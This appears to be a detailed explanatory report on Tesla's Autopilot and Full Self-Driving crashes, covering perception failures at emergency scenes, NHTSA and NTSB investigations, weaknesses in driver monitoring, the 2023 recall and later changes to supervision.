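|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Original | 0.50 | 51% | 24% |
| YOLOv3 | Retrained | 0.54 | 89% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | Retrained, flare removed | 0.71 | 100% | 7% |
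| Faster R-CNN | Original | 0.63 | 71% | 28% |
| Faster R-CNN | Retrained | 0.80 | 91% | 62% |
| Faster R-CNN | Retrained, flare removed | 0.81 | 95% | 61% |
| SSD | Original | 0.49 | 47% | 23% |
| SSD | Retrained | 0.40 | 27% | 11% |
| SSD | Retrained, flare removed | 0.56 | 56% | 21% |

The study's headline gain of 0.20 in average confidence is for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together. SSD gained only 0.07, and retraining alone made it worse. Retraining produced nearly all of the gain for Faster R-CNN, whereas YOLOv3 needed both steps.

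The benefit also depends on where a carmaker sets the confidence threshold. At 0.5, the improved YOLOv3 detects every vehicle that the original found only half the time. At 0.8, it does worse than the original, though running the original alongside it might recover some of the loss. The reported metrics all concern confidence and don't count false detections, which matter because pooling the output of two detectors can add phantom objects as well as real ones.

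Caracetamol would be a more fundamental fix than the emergency-light update because it helps the car detect a vehicle ahead, which the car can then brake for. But it is still specific to flashing lights, so it wouldn't help with an unlit trailer. More confident detection also wouldn't help if the software ignores stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above a certain speed, as Ford's does.

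### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA has since investigated a wider version of the same camera problem in Full Self-Driving. It opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA closed the preliminary phase with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and opened the new one with a second document of the same title.

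The suspected defect is in the degradation detector, a part of the software that Tesla introduced when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. The detector is supposed to recognise when the cameras can't work properly and warn the driver. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

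Tesla started work on an improved degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened the previous November. When NHTSA asked what difference the improvement would have made, Tesla's analysis indicated that it "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. "Affected" could mean anything from an earlier warning to no crash at all, and by Tesla's own estimate the improvement would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA had asked for the same kind of replay for the emergency-light update in 2021, but this time the result is public. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the improvement or which cars had it.

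A degradation detector is broader than a flashing-light detector because, in principle, it responds to anything that spoils the image. But it doesn't restore the missing view, so the driver has to take over in time. Tesla has also claimed a more direct fix, telling investors in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the degradation caused by glare. If that is right, the cars would detect more in bright light, but no way of reading a camera sensor can recover light that fog or dust has blocked.

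In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla to assess whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and what increase in missed hazards Tesla accepted each time it reduced false braking in poor visibility.

The same letter requests everything behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly shows Tesla knew radar could catch what cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the document's title. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek's editor that ordinary radar added more noise than information, but conceded that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras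 alone. Radar penetrates fog and dust far better than cameras do and is good at tracking moving vehicles, so it might have helped in some of the FSD crashes. It seems less likely to prevent crashes into parked fire trucks, because Teslas with radar hit those too.

According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically finishes an engineering analysis within eighteen months, which would mean by September 2027.

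### Whether end-to-end networks made perception more general

Tesla also made a much larger change to FSD in early 2024, when version 12 introduced an end-to-end neural network for city driving. In a conventional driving system, one program detects objects, another predicts how they will move and a third plans a path, so an object that the detector misses never reaches the planner. An end-to-end network is a single system, trained on recordings of human driving, that turns camera images into driving commands.

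End-to-end driving is a plausible general fix for the stopped-object problem. The network can learn that people slow down for cones, brake lights and a large shape in the lane without having to label anything a fire truck or push a score past a fixed threshold. It could also pick up cues that no engineer thought to write a rule for. But recordings of ordinary driving contain few vehicles stopped in a fast lane, so the network has few examples to learn from. It also depends on the same cameras, and training can't supply detail that they didn't record.

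In its July letter, NHTSA cites two strong claims Tesla has made about FSD. In one post, Tesla said that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". In another, about a video of FSD steering around an emergency vehicle, it credited the system with adapting to unexpected scenarios. NHTSA asks Tesla whether each claim matches what the system has demonstrated in testing or use. The video shows that the car can handle such a scene, but doesn't show how often it fails.

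The reduced-visibility crashes don't settle the question either, because the fatal one came before version 12 and NHTSA's summaries don't give the software version for the others. There is weak evidence from Smart Summon, which moves a car at low speed with nobody in the driver's seat. CBT News reports that cars using the feature had hit parked cars, garage doors and gates. In February 2025 Tesla added a network that reconstructs which parts of the surroundings are occupied, which in principle doesn't require recognising the object. Nine months later, according to *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026), it added detections from a separate neural network. For this feature at least, Tesla found that adding another detector could still improve on its more general network, although Smart Summon may not share FSD's driving software.

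A proper test would compare failures per mile before and after the change, in similar conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any performance comparisons across versions, and for monthly mileage in each driving mode. The requested mileage data starts in July 2024, after version 12 had reached customers, so on its own it would give no baseline for the older software. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those on version comparisons, photon counting and the radar document. The public may not see the answers. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response in the inquiry confidential "in perpetuity", including its analysis of how effective FSD is.

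## Why the supervision layer failed

When a Level 2 system misses a stopped vehicle, the driver has to brake. In most of the crashes described below, the driver had time to brake but didn't. For years, Autopilot checked whether the driver was supervising by measuring force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply without looking at the road.

### How Autopilot checked its driver

Autopilot used a sensor to detect torque, the small turning force that a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. If the sensor measured none for long enough, Autopilot began a series of warnings. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes these warnings in the Tesla that drove under a tractor-trailer near Williston, Florida, in 2016. Autopilot first displayed a message on the instrument panel to hold the wheel, followed by a chime, a louder chime,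 and a final message. If the driver still did nothing, the car stopped in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Applying torque restarted the sequence, and a driver could do this any number of times.

Above 45 miles per hour, the first message appeared after one to five minutes without torque, and it came later if the Tesla was following another vehicle. At lower speeds it usually didn't appear at all. On his last trip the Williston driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes, during which the sensor detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. He received seven messages and six chimes but never let the warnings reach the louder chime, so by the system's standard he was supervising adequately. His last recorded action, almost two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 miles per hour.

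In September 2016, Tesla shortened the time before the first warning at highway speeds to two minutes without wheel movement, or three behind another vehicle. A driver who received three warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until the next restart. By 2020, the warnings escalated from a grey icon with a flashing blue light to red icons and tones, followed by a slowdown and a lockout for the rest of the drive. These changes reduced how long a driver could go without moving the wheel, but Tesla still counted moving the wheel as supervision.

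The NTSB concluded in 2017 that steering-wheel torque was a "poor surrogate" for attention because driving is a visual task, and a driver can touch the wheel without looking up. It also cited research showing that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them, so even drivers who mean to supervise tend to lose focus. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers develop a better way to sense whether drivers were engaged. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) still listed the recommendation as open, with an acceptable response from five carmakers and an unacceptable one from the sixth.

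NHTSA, which unlike the NTSB can require a recall, was slower to see a defect. It investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed the case, saying it had not identified "a safety-related defect trend". In June 2020, it told the NTSB that it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted (NHTSA, 2020). By then, four of the sixteen first-responder crashes that NHTSA later listed had happened.

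### Sixteen crashes with time to brake

In the first of the sixteen, at Culver City in 2018, the driver wasn't even applying enough force to the wheel to register on the torque sensor. The vehicle ahead changed lanes, leaving a parked fire truck in his Tesla's path. According to Consumer Reports, the car sped up from 21 miles per hour towards a set speed of 80, and the driver told investigators that he didn't see the truck until after the crash. The Culver City Observer's *NTSB Issues Report on Tesla Crash with Culver City Fire Engine* (2019) adds that the sensor detected no hands on the wheel while this happened and that the collision warning came 0.49 seconds before impact.

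In the later crashes, the drivers mostly met the sensor's requirements. They also had time to stop. NHTSA reported in June 2022 that the scene was in view for an average of eight seconds, or about 250 metres at 70 miles per hour. A comfortable stop takes about 160 metres, which would have left the average driver almost three seconds to notice the scene and react. Hard braking would have left more than five seconds.

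On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. At about 70 mph, the car would then have been within 31 metres of the obstacle, so a driver who was waiting for Autopilot to hand over would have had too little time to avoid the crash.

NHTSA had detailed data for eleven of the sixteen crashes:

- None of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.
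- All eleven cars recorded hands on the wheel leading up to the impact.
- Nine cars gave no driver-monitoring alert until the last minute before the crash. Four of those gave none at all after the driver last engaged Autopilot.

Elsewhere in the same document, NHTSA says that only two of the drivers received an alert within five minutes of the crash. That doesn't quite match the wording about the last minute, but in either version most of the drivers had received no recent warning. NHTSA inferred that they may have been complying with the monitoring system as Tesla designed it.

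The car infers "hands on the wheel" from torque, so the reading shows only that something was applying torque to the wheel. Eleven crashes are also a small sample, but NHTSA's wider review supports the same conclusion. The agency looked closely at 191 crashes of many kinds and excluded 85 because outside factors had contributed or there was too little evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver intervened ineffectively or not at all. Detailed logs existed for 43 crashes, and in 37 of them the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. This is weaker evidence than the readings from the eleven crashes, because some drivers may have grabbed the wheel when they saw the obstacle.

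NHTSA also wrote that driver misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly when the behaviour is foreseeable from the system's design. ISO 21448 treats foreseeable misuse in much the same way.

### The same failure away from emergency scenes

Before closing the investigation in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside about half because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. Of the remaining 467, 211 were frontal crashes, the category that includes the first-responder crashes. Thirteen of these were fatal, killing fourteen people.

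For 109 frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been in view of an attentive driver:

| Time in view before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

The hazard was in view for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes. NHTSA could establish how the driver responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered away that late or not at all.

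These percentages come only from crashes, so they mostly leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time. The 82% therefore doesn't measure how often Autopilot's users fail to respond to a hazard. NHTSA also published no comparable figure for unassisted drivers, some of whom hit things they had time to see. The figures do show that when Autopilot failed to respond to an obstacle, the monitoring had often left the driver unprepared to take over. NHTSA found late or absent reactions across all versions of Tesla's hardware.

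Two of its examples did not involve a parked emergency vehicle. One is the Warrenton crash, in which the car hit a crossing tractor-trailer. In the other, in North Carolina in March 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed hit a child getting off a school bus. The child was seriously injured and was airlifted from the scene. NHTSA judged that both the bus and the child would have been visible to an attentive driver, who could have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

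The cars were Model Ys from 2023 and 2022, and Tesla had released the emergency-light update for that model in 2021. Both cars probably had the update, but it did not protect against a crossing trailer or a child in the road. A driver who was watching the road could have responded to either.

### What a perfect emergency-light patch could have prevented

A rough estimate from NHTSA's two analyses is that the emergency-light update could have prevented at most about 11% of frontal crashes. The agency's detailed data cover January 2018 to August 2022 and include 143 frontal crashes. All sixteen first-responder crashes happened in that period, so a perfect patch on every Tesla from the start would have prevented 16 of the 143.

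The estimate is lower under the update's actual conditions. The update works only at night, which excludes the Culver City crash. Up to four of the other crashes involved crash attenuator trucks, whose warning lights may not count as emergency lights. If all five are excluded, the patch would have prevented 11 of the 143 crashes, or about 8%.

The true share could also be higher. NHTSA compiled its list to describe a pattern, and the latest crash on it happened in January 2022, so the 143 may include other collisions with emergency vehicles. If the list omitted as many as it included, the share would be about 22%. Some cars had the real update for the last eleven months of the period, and neither count includes any crashes it prevented.

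The patch looks considerably better when we count injuries. NHTSA recorded fifteen injuries in the first-responder crashes and 49 in all 143 frontal crashes. If it counted them the same way both times, emergency scenes accounted for about 31% of the injuries. They accounted for one death out of ten. An engineer choosing what to fix first could reasonably have started with emergency scenes, even though most frontal crashes happened elsewhere.

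A similar estimate for supervision is higher. In 54% of the measurable frontal crashes, the hazard was in view for at least five seconds. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 156 metres in five seconds, more than twice the distance it needs for a hard stop. Perfectly attentive drivers would probably have prevented most of these crashes and some of those with less warning. This estimate is also an upper limit, because no monitoring system makes drivers perfectly attentive.

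### How Autopilot compared with other systems

NHTSA requested information from twelve other carmakers in 2021 and later tested some of their Level 2 cars alongside Tesla's. It called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a weak check on the driver with a system that would operate in a wide range of conditions. In its closing summary, NHTSA wrote that this mismatch had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

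In the other cars that NHTSA tested, a driver could nudge the wheel and the system would yield, then resume centring the car by itself. Autopilot resisted the nudge, and if the driver pushed harder, Autosteer switched off. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. This design may also have contributed to 111 other crashes in which drivers appeared to have switched Autosteer off without realising it while the cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the driver overriding Autosteer.

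NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver isn't in control. Other carmakers tended to use words such as "assist" or "sense".

The agency did not base its conclusion on crash counts, which would have been misleading. The NTSB found that between July 2021 and December 2025 Tesla filed 2,439 reports of incidents involving Level 2 systems, about 85% of the total, while Ford filed 35. But Tesla's cars can automatically notify the company of a serious crash, and Ford's data programmes were not designed to do so. Ford learned of one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes from a message board. Tesla's data also have gaps, because the company generally receives crash data only when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to police.

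NHTSA compared monitoring designs rather than crash outcomes. It made a good case that Tesla's monitoring was weaker than its competitors', but its evidence doesn't show how many crashes a competitor's monitoring would have prevented.

### How drivers adapt to the alerts

Drivers also learn how a monitoring system works. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed fourteen first-time users of partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The cars had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot's monitoring didn't use it at the time. The researchers filmed the drivers and coded their glances, hands and any other activity frame by frame around each alert.

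The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary by the insurers' research institute that ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that in about half of these alerts the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to register. The check could therefore flag a driver who was holding the wheel and watching the road, while an occasional tug on the wheel could satisfy it even if the driver was reading a phone.

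Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to respond before the warnings became unpleasant. They also spent more of the time around each alert looking away from the road, doing other things or keeping both hands off the wheel. After an alert ended, they took their hands off again sooner.

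A manufacturer that looked only at the escalations would have seen a large improvement. Mueller drew the partly hopeful conclusion that escalating alerts are very effective at changing what drivers do. But these alerts rewarded drivers for moving the wheel, so drivers got better at moving it.

The study is small, and a few people may have had a large effect on the results. One driver accounted for twelve of the sixteen lockouts. Tesla also updated the software repeatedly during the study, and the researchers didn't try to separate the effects of the updates from those of experience. But IIHS reports similar behavior among 29 people who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. All three groups in that study ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unaided. The last group drove after Volvo had updated its attention reminders, yet they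 were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist. The researchers had recruited that group differently, so the comparison can't show whether the update helped. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, in an earlier study of Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged after a month's use.

### Cameras that watch the driver's eyes

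A camera that tracks where the driver is looking is the obvious improvement on a torque sensor. Ford's BlueCruise has one on the steering column, and it was working during both of the fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024. The NTSB worked out how each driver's inattention had gone undetected.

Camera data from the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash show that the driver looked at the car's central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Ford's software issued an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each glance at the road restarted the count. He had looked away for a total of fourteen to twenty of the last thirty seconds.

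Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has a stricter test for its top ratings. The car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds out of thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit. But another alert might not have saved anyone, because he had received one eight seconds before the crash and had gone back to the screen.

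The Philadelphia driver appeared attentive. The camera recorded her looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before impact, but an image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators seated another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held there. Each time, the software classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired and travelling at about 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone, so better gaze monitoring would have addressed only one of several causes.

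The NTSB considers a camera combined with a torque sensor an improvement on a torque sensor alone. A camera can catch a driver who keeps a hand on the wheel while looking down at a phone, which a torque sensor can't. But Ford's software still counted drivers as paying attention to the road if they looked towards it, even for only a fifth of a second.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems. At a minimum, the monitoring should add up short glances away from the road and distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that the two crashes would have happened even with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers.

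The NTSB also argued that carmakers shouldn't rely on monitoring alone. It said directives and warnings have limited effect, and preferred systems designed to keep the driver involved, such as those that let driver and car share the steering. Research it cited found that shared steering holds the lane less precisely but keeps drivers more engaged, possibly because they can feel when the car's steering needs correcting. Autopilot instead resisted the driver's steering, which discouraged involvement.

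### Tesla's case for the driver's responsibility

In a statement about the Culver City crash, printed by Fortune (2019), Tesla said its monitoring "repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility to remain attentive" and bars the use of Autopilot when drivers ignore the warnings. The company also said that it had adjusted the intervals between warnings, and that its data showed that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance.

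Some of the blame placed on drivers is fair. The manual in force at the time of the Williston crash told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, and that driver had received thirteen reminders on his last trip. The NTSB named his inattention as part of the probable cause. Misunderstanding a subtle instruction also does not explain why the driver in the 2018 Mountain View crash was playing a game on a phone at highway speed.

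Tesla's lockout penalizes drivers for ignoring warnings, but in most of the eleven first-responder crashes with detailed data, the drivers had received no recent alert, so the lockout did not apply. If drivers could comply with the monitoring and still miss a fire truck for eight seconds, stricter enforcement of the same check would not have solved the problem.

Tesla's safety comparison is hard to assess. The company usually reports miles driven per crash, counting only crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired, which leaves out most crashes that police record. People also use Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile with or without it. Even if drivers using Autopilot were safer on average, the system could still have had a defect that caused avoidable deaths.

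In December 2023, Tesla told NHTSA that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse, and recalled the cars. Complaints about supervision have continued, and in September 2026 a House Democrat urged NHTSA to act on misuse of both Autopilot and FSD, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

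## The 2023 recall as a broader fix to supervision

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads, because Autopilot's controls might not stop drivers from misusing it. Since NHTSA had opened its investigation, this recall (23V838) was the first fix to address an underlying weakness, poor supervision by drivers, rather than one kind of driving scene.

According to the defect description in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls may in certain circumstances not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla gave no cause in the space for one, and wrote that it was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Because the report names only an outcome, misuse, outsiders can't tell whether Tesla thought the problem was the wheel sensor,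 the timing of the warnings or the roads on which Autopilot works.

### The five parts of the remedy

Tesla sent the remedy over the air, starting with software version 2023.44.30. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, the agency matched each of the five changes to a failure:

| Failure | Change | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| The driver overrides Autosteer by accident and doesn't notice that it is off | Optional single-pull activation, under which an override also switches off the cruise control and the car slows noticeably | The older double-pull activation remained the default in recalled cars |
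| The driver uses Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls, such as traffic lights | Autopilot still works on these roads |
| The driver stops supervising as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation | The car uses the same sensors |
| The driver repeatedly stops supervising | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | A driver who satisfies the checks without watching the road earns no suspension |
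| The driver overlooks the warnings | Larger text, higher on the centre screen | Only the Model 3 and Model Y get this change |

Single-pull activation, the most direct of these repairs, addresses the 111 earlier crashes in which drivers had apparently switched off Autosteer without noticing. With the new setting, the car slows when Autosteer switches off, which alerts the driver to the change. But owners of recalled cars had to find the setting in a menu and turn it on. They could also turn it off again, even while driving, as NHTSA's testers found.

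The remedy did less to limit where drivers could use the system. According to Tesla's recall report, Autosteer is meant for controlled-access highways, unless working with the separate feature for city streets. Fortune (2023) found Tesla's documents unclear about whether the update would restrict Autopilot to certain areas, and reported that Consumer Reports could still use it on other roads after installing the update.

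The remedy changed fairly little on long highway drives. The closer monitoring applies just after activation, and the stricter checks apply near traffic controls off the highway. Half an hour into a highway drive, a driver would notice only the threat of suspension and, in some models, larger warnings. Yet the first-responder crashes happened on highways, and few of the drivers whose crashes had detailed records had received a recent warning. Because larger text doesn't help when no warning appears, the remedy would have helped the other drivers only if it also made the car better at detecting inattention. In May 2024, NHTSA was still asking Tesla whether the recall had changed how Autopilot used the cabin camera.

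According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, the first cars to receive the remedy had a cabin camera and one of the two newer Autopilot computers. The recall also covered Model S cars built as early as 2012. Because Tesla added no hardware, Autopilot still relied on the steering wheel to detect whether drivers were paying attention in cars without a cabin camera.

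The recall also did not change how the car perceives its surroundings. Michael Brooks, director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, welcomed the extra warnings but told Daily Maverick (2023) that he saw no fix for the system's "repeated failures to detect and respond to emergency personnel", the problem that the investigation had started with.

### Tests of updated cars

A Washington Post columnist tried the update in his own Tesla within weeks. As he recounts in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Controversy Continues After Software Update* (2023), the car steered itself through San Francisco on streets that Autopilot wasn't designed for, and let him keep his hands off the wheel for a minute or more at a time. He could also activate Autopilot while a sticker covered the cabin camera.

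Consumer Reports testers also got past the camera. They covered the lens completely, and Autopilot still worked on all types of road without a warning, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Updated Autopilot Still Not Safe Enough, Consumer Reports Says*. They judged the suspension policy too unreliable to encourage safer driving.

NHTSA promised at the time of the recall to test several Teslas at its vehicle research centre in Ohio (CleanTechnica, 2023). Its testers found no difference in when the warnings began between cars without the remedy and remedied cars whose cameras they had obscured.

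These tests involved few cars, and they show that drivers can get around the checks but do not measure how many do. A remedied car may well warn sooner than before if its camera has a clear view of the driver. But the NHTSA result suggests that Tesla did not change the timing of the steering-wheel check. If so, the remedy did least for cars without a camera and for drivers who deliberately cover theirs.

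### Twenty crashes and a second inquiry

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened another, RQ24009, to examine whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites the agency's concerns about crashes in remedied cars and the results of its own tests. It also cites Tesla's statement that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let them reverse it, and Tesla's release of related updates outside the recall.

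NHTSA knew of two such updates, one meant to reduce crashes in which the car hydroplanes (loses its grip on a wet road) and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes where traffic has to turn. The agency asked Tesla why it had left them out of the recall and whether it intended to file a new one, much as it had asked about the emergency-light update in 2021. It also asked how many crashes Tesla had expected each update to prevent, and how many each had prevented.

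By May 2024 Tesla had already changed the remedy, altering the sensitivity and sampling period of the closer monitoring after activation. NHTSA said it would evaluate the change but didn't say whether the new check was stricter or looser.

The crashes attracted the most attention. NHTSA had found 20 in cars with the remedy installed, with no recorded injuries, and they fell into the same three types as NHTSA had identified before the recall:

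| Crash type | Before the recall | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal crash | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Autosteer overridden by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

As with the emergency-light update, a crash count means little without mileage, so twenty crashes in about four and a half months don't show whether the remedy reduced the crash rate. If the old software would have produced forty crashes over the same miles, for example, the remedy halved the rate. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly Autopilot mileage from January 2021 up to the recall, and then for weekly mileage in cars with and without the remedy.

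The mix of crash types provides some evidence without mileage data. If the remedy had halved frontal crashes, where inattention matters most, and not changed the other two types, frontal crashes would have made up about 29% of the total, or roughly six of the twenty. There were nine, but even with that effect, nine or more would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so this is only slight evidence against it. A remedy that reduced all three types equally would leave the mix unchanged, and if Tesla's separate update reduced hydroplaning, the share of frontal crashes would have risen even with a useful remedy.

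Tesla could have provided better evidence than either count. NHTSA requested weekly numbers of warnings, strikes and suspensions, and asked whether Tesla had tested each change on human participants or predicted the percentage of crashes it would prevent. The weekly numbers would show how drivers responded, but strikes could fall either because drivers were watching the road or because they had learned what the sensors check.

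Tesla first responded on 1 July 2024, and the whole response is confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). In late August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 4 September to submit its attachments on the updates outside the recall, because the company had reported technical difficulties. That extension is the last known public step in the inquiry. As of early December 2026, there is no public record that NHTSA has closed RQ24009 or reached a finding, and no recent statement that it is still working on it. Claims Journal's September 2026 list of the agency's Tesla investigations included the two into FSD but not this one.

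### Monitoring after the recall

RQ24009 excludes FSD, so it does not cover Tesla's later changes to how it monitors FSD drivers. But FSD also requires driver supervision, and Tesla has repeatedly relaxed the monitoring meant to ensure it.

Elon Musk said in 2023 that Tesla would gradually reduce the demand for steering-wheel torque as safety improved, and rely more on the cabin camera. In May 2025 a Tesla vice-president, Ashok Elluswamy, confirmed that FSD version 13.2.9 had also loosened the camera's warnings. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Confirms Reduced Driver Monitoring on FSD v13.2.9* describes the change as undocumented. Late that year Musk said that FSD would allow phone use depending on the surrounding traffic. Fortune (2025) pointed out that texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state, and Tesla still told drivers in the Model Y manual not to use handheld devices with Autopilot.

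Teslarati, a Tesla news site, tried texting with FSD on and found that the car seemed to give fewer alerts about the phone. In May 2026 the site again reported fewer warnings, in FSD version 14.3.3.

Tesla then reversed direction with a June 2026 update that kept the same FSD version but made the monitoring more sensitive and better at tracking the driver's gaze, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026). When Teslarati tried it in FSD's most aggressive driving mode, the car issued one warning while the driver changed the music and two while he adjusted the navigation. The test was informal, and Tesla has published nothing that shows whether drivers looked at the road more after any of these changes.

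Some of the loosening may be reasonable. A warning does no good if the driver is already watching the road, and a camera can avoid some of the false alarms a torque sensor produces. But if Tesla relaxes supervision because the car has become more capable, the driver is less prepared for the failures that remain. Tesla can also remove a stricter check as easily as it added it, through an over-the-air update, and owners may not know.

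In 2025, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla with a related concern about new messages that suggested FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. She said the messages could promote FSD to people unable to supervise it, contrary to Tesla's own manuals. She also asked whether they were connected to Tesla's public statements that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

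### The end of Autopilot sales

Tesla no longer sells Autopilot with new cars in the United States or Canada. On 22 January 2026 it stopped including Autosteer as standard, CBT News reported, and new buyers who want it have to subscribe to FSD for $99 a month. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control still comes with every car, according to Edmunds, a car-buying guide.

Tesla probably discontinued Autopilot in the US because of a dispute over the name. *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles* (Ro, 2026) explained that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had argued that "Autopilot" misleads buyers and had threatened to suspend Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. NHTSA had also objected to the name in 2024. In April 2026, however, Tesla changed "Autopilot" to "Self-Driving" in the car's interface, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD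 v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. It's hard to see how the new name gives drivers a more accurate idea of their responsibilities.

The decision applied to new cars, so it didn't remove Autopilot from the roughly two million recalled cars. As those cars age, the recall will protect a shrinking share of Tesla's drivers. A new buyer who wants the car to steer gets FSD, whose monitoring can change with each release.

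### Drivers who appear to be asleep

On 9 September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the Department of Transportation what it was doing about drivers who misuse Autopilot and FSD. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026) cites an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos, 17 of them posted that year, of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. He asked for NHTSA's assessment of the cabin camera, including how well it works when it is obstructed or the driver wears sunglasses, and what findings would lead the agency to seek a recall. He requested answers by 30 September.

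If even a few of the videos are genuine, some drivers can still stop supervising altogether while the car keeps going. Some told NBC they had evaded the camera with sunglasses or by blocking it, and *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*, from Electrek, describes owners who drape a folded banknote over the lens. The columnist and Consumer Reports had found the same weakness after the recall, though in many of the videos the driver may have been using FSD rather than Autopilot. Carscoops couldn't tell which system was on in a clip it described of a woman nodding off in a Model X.

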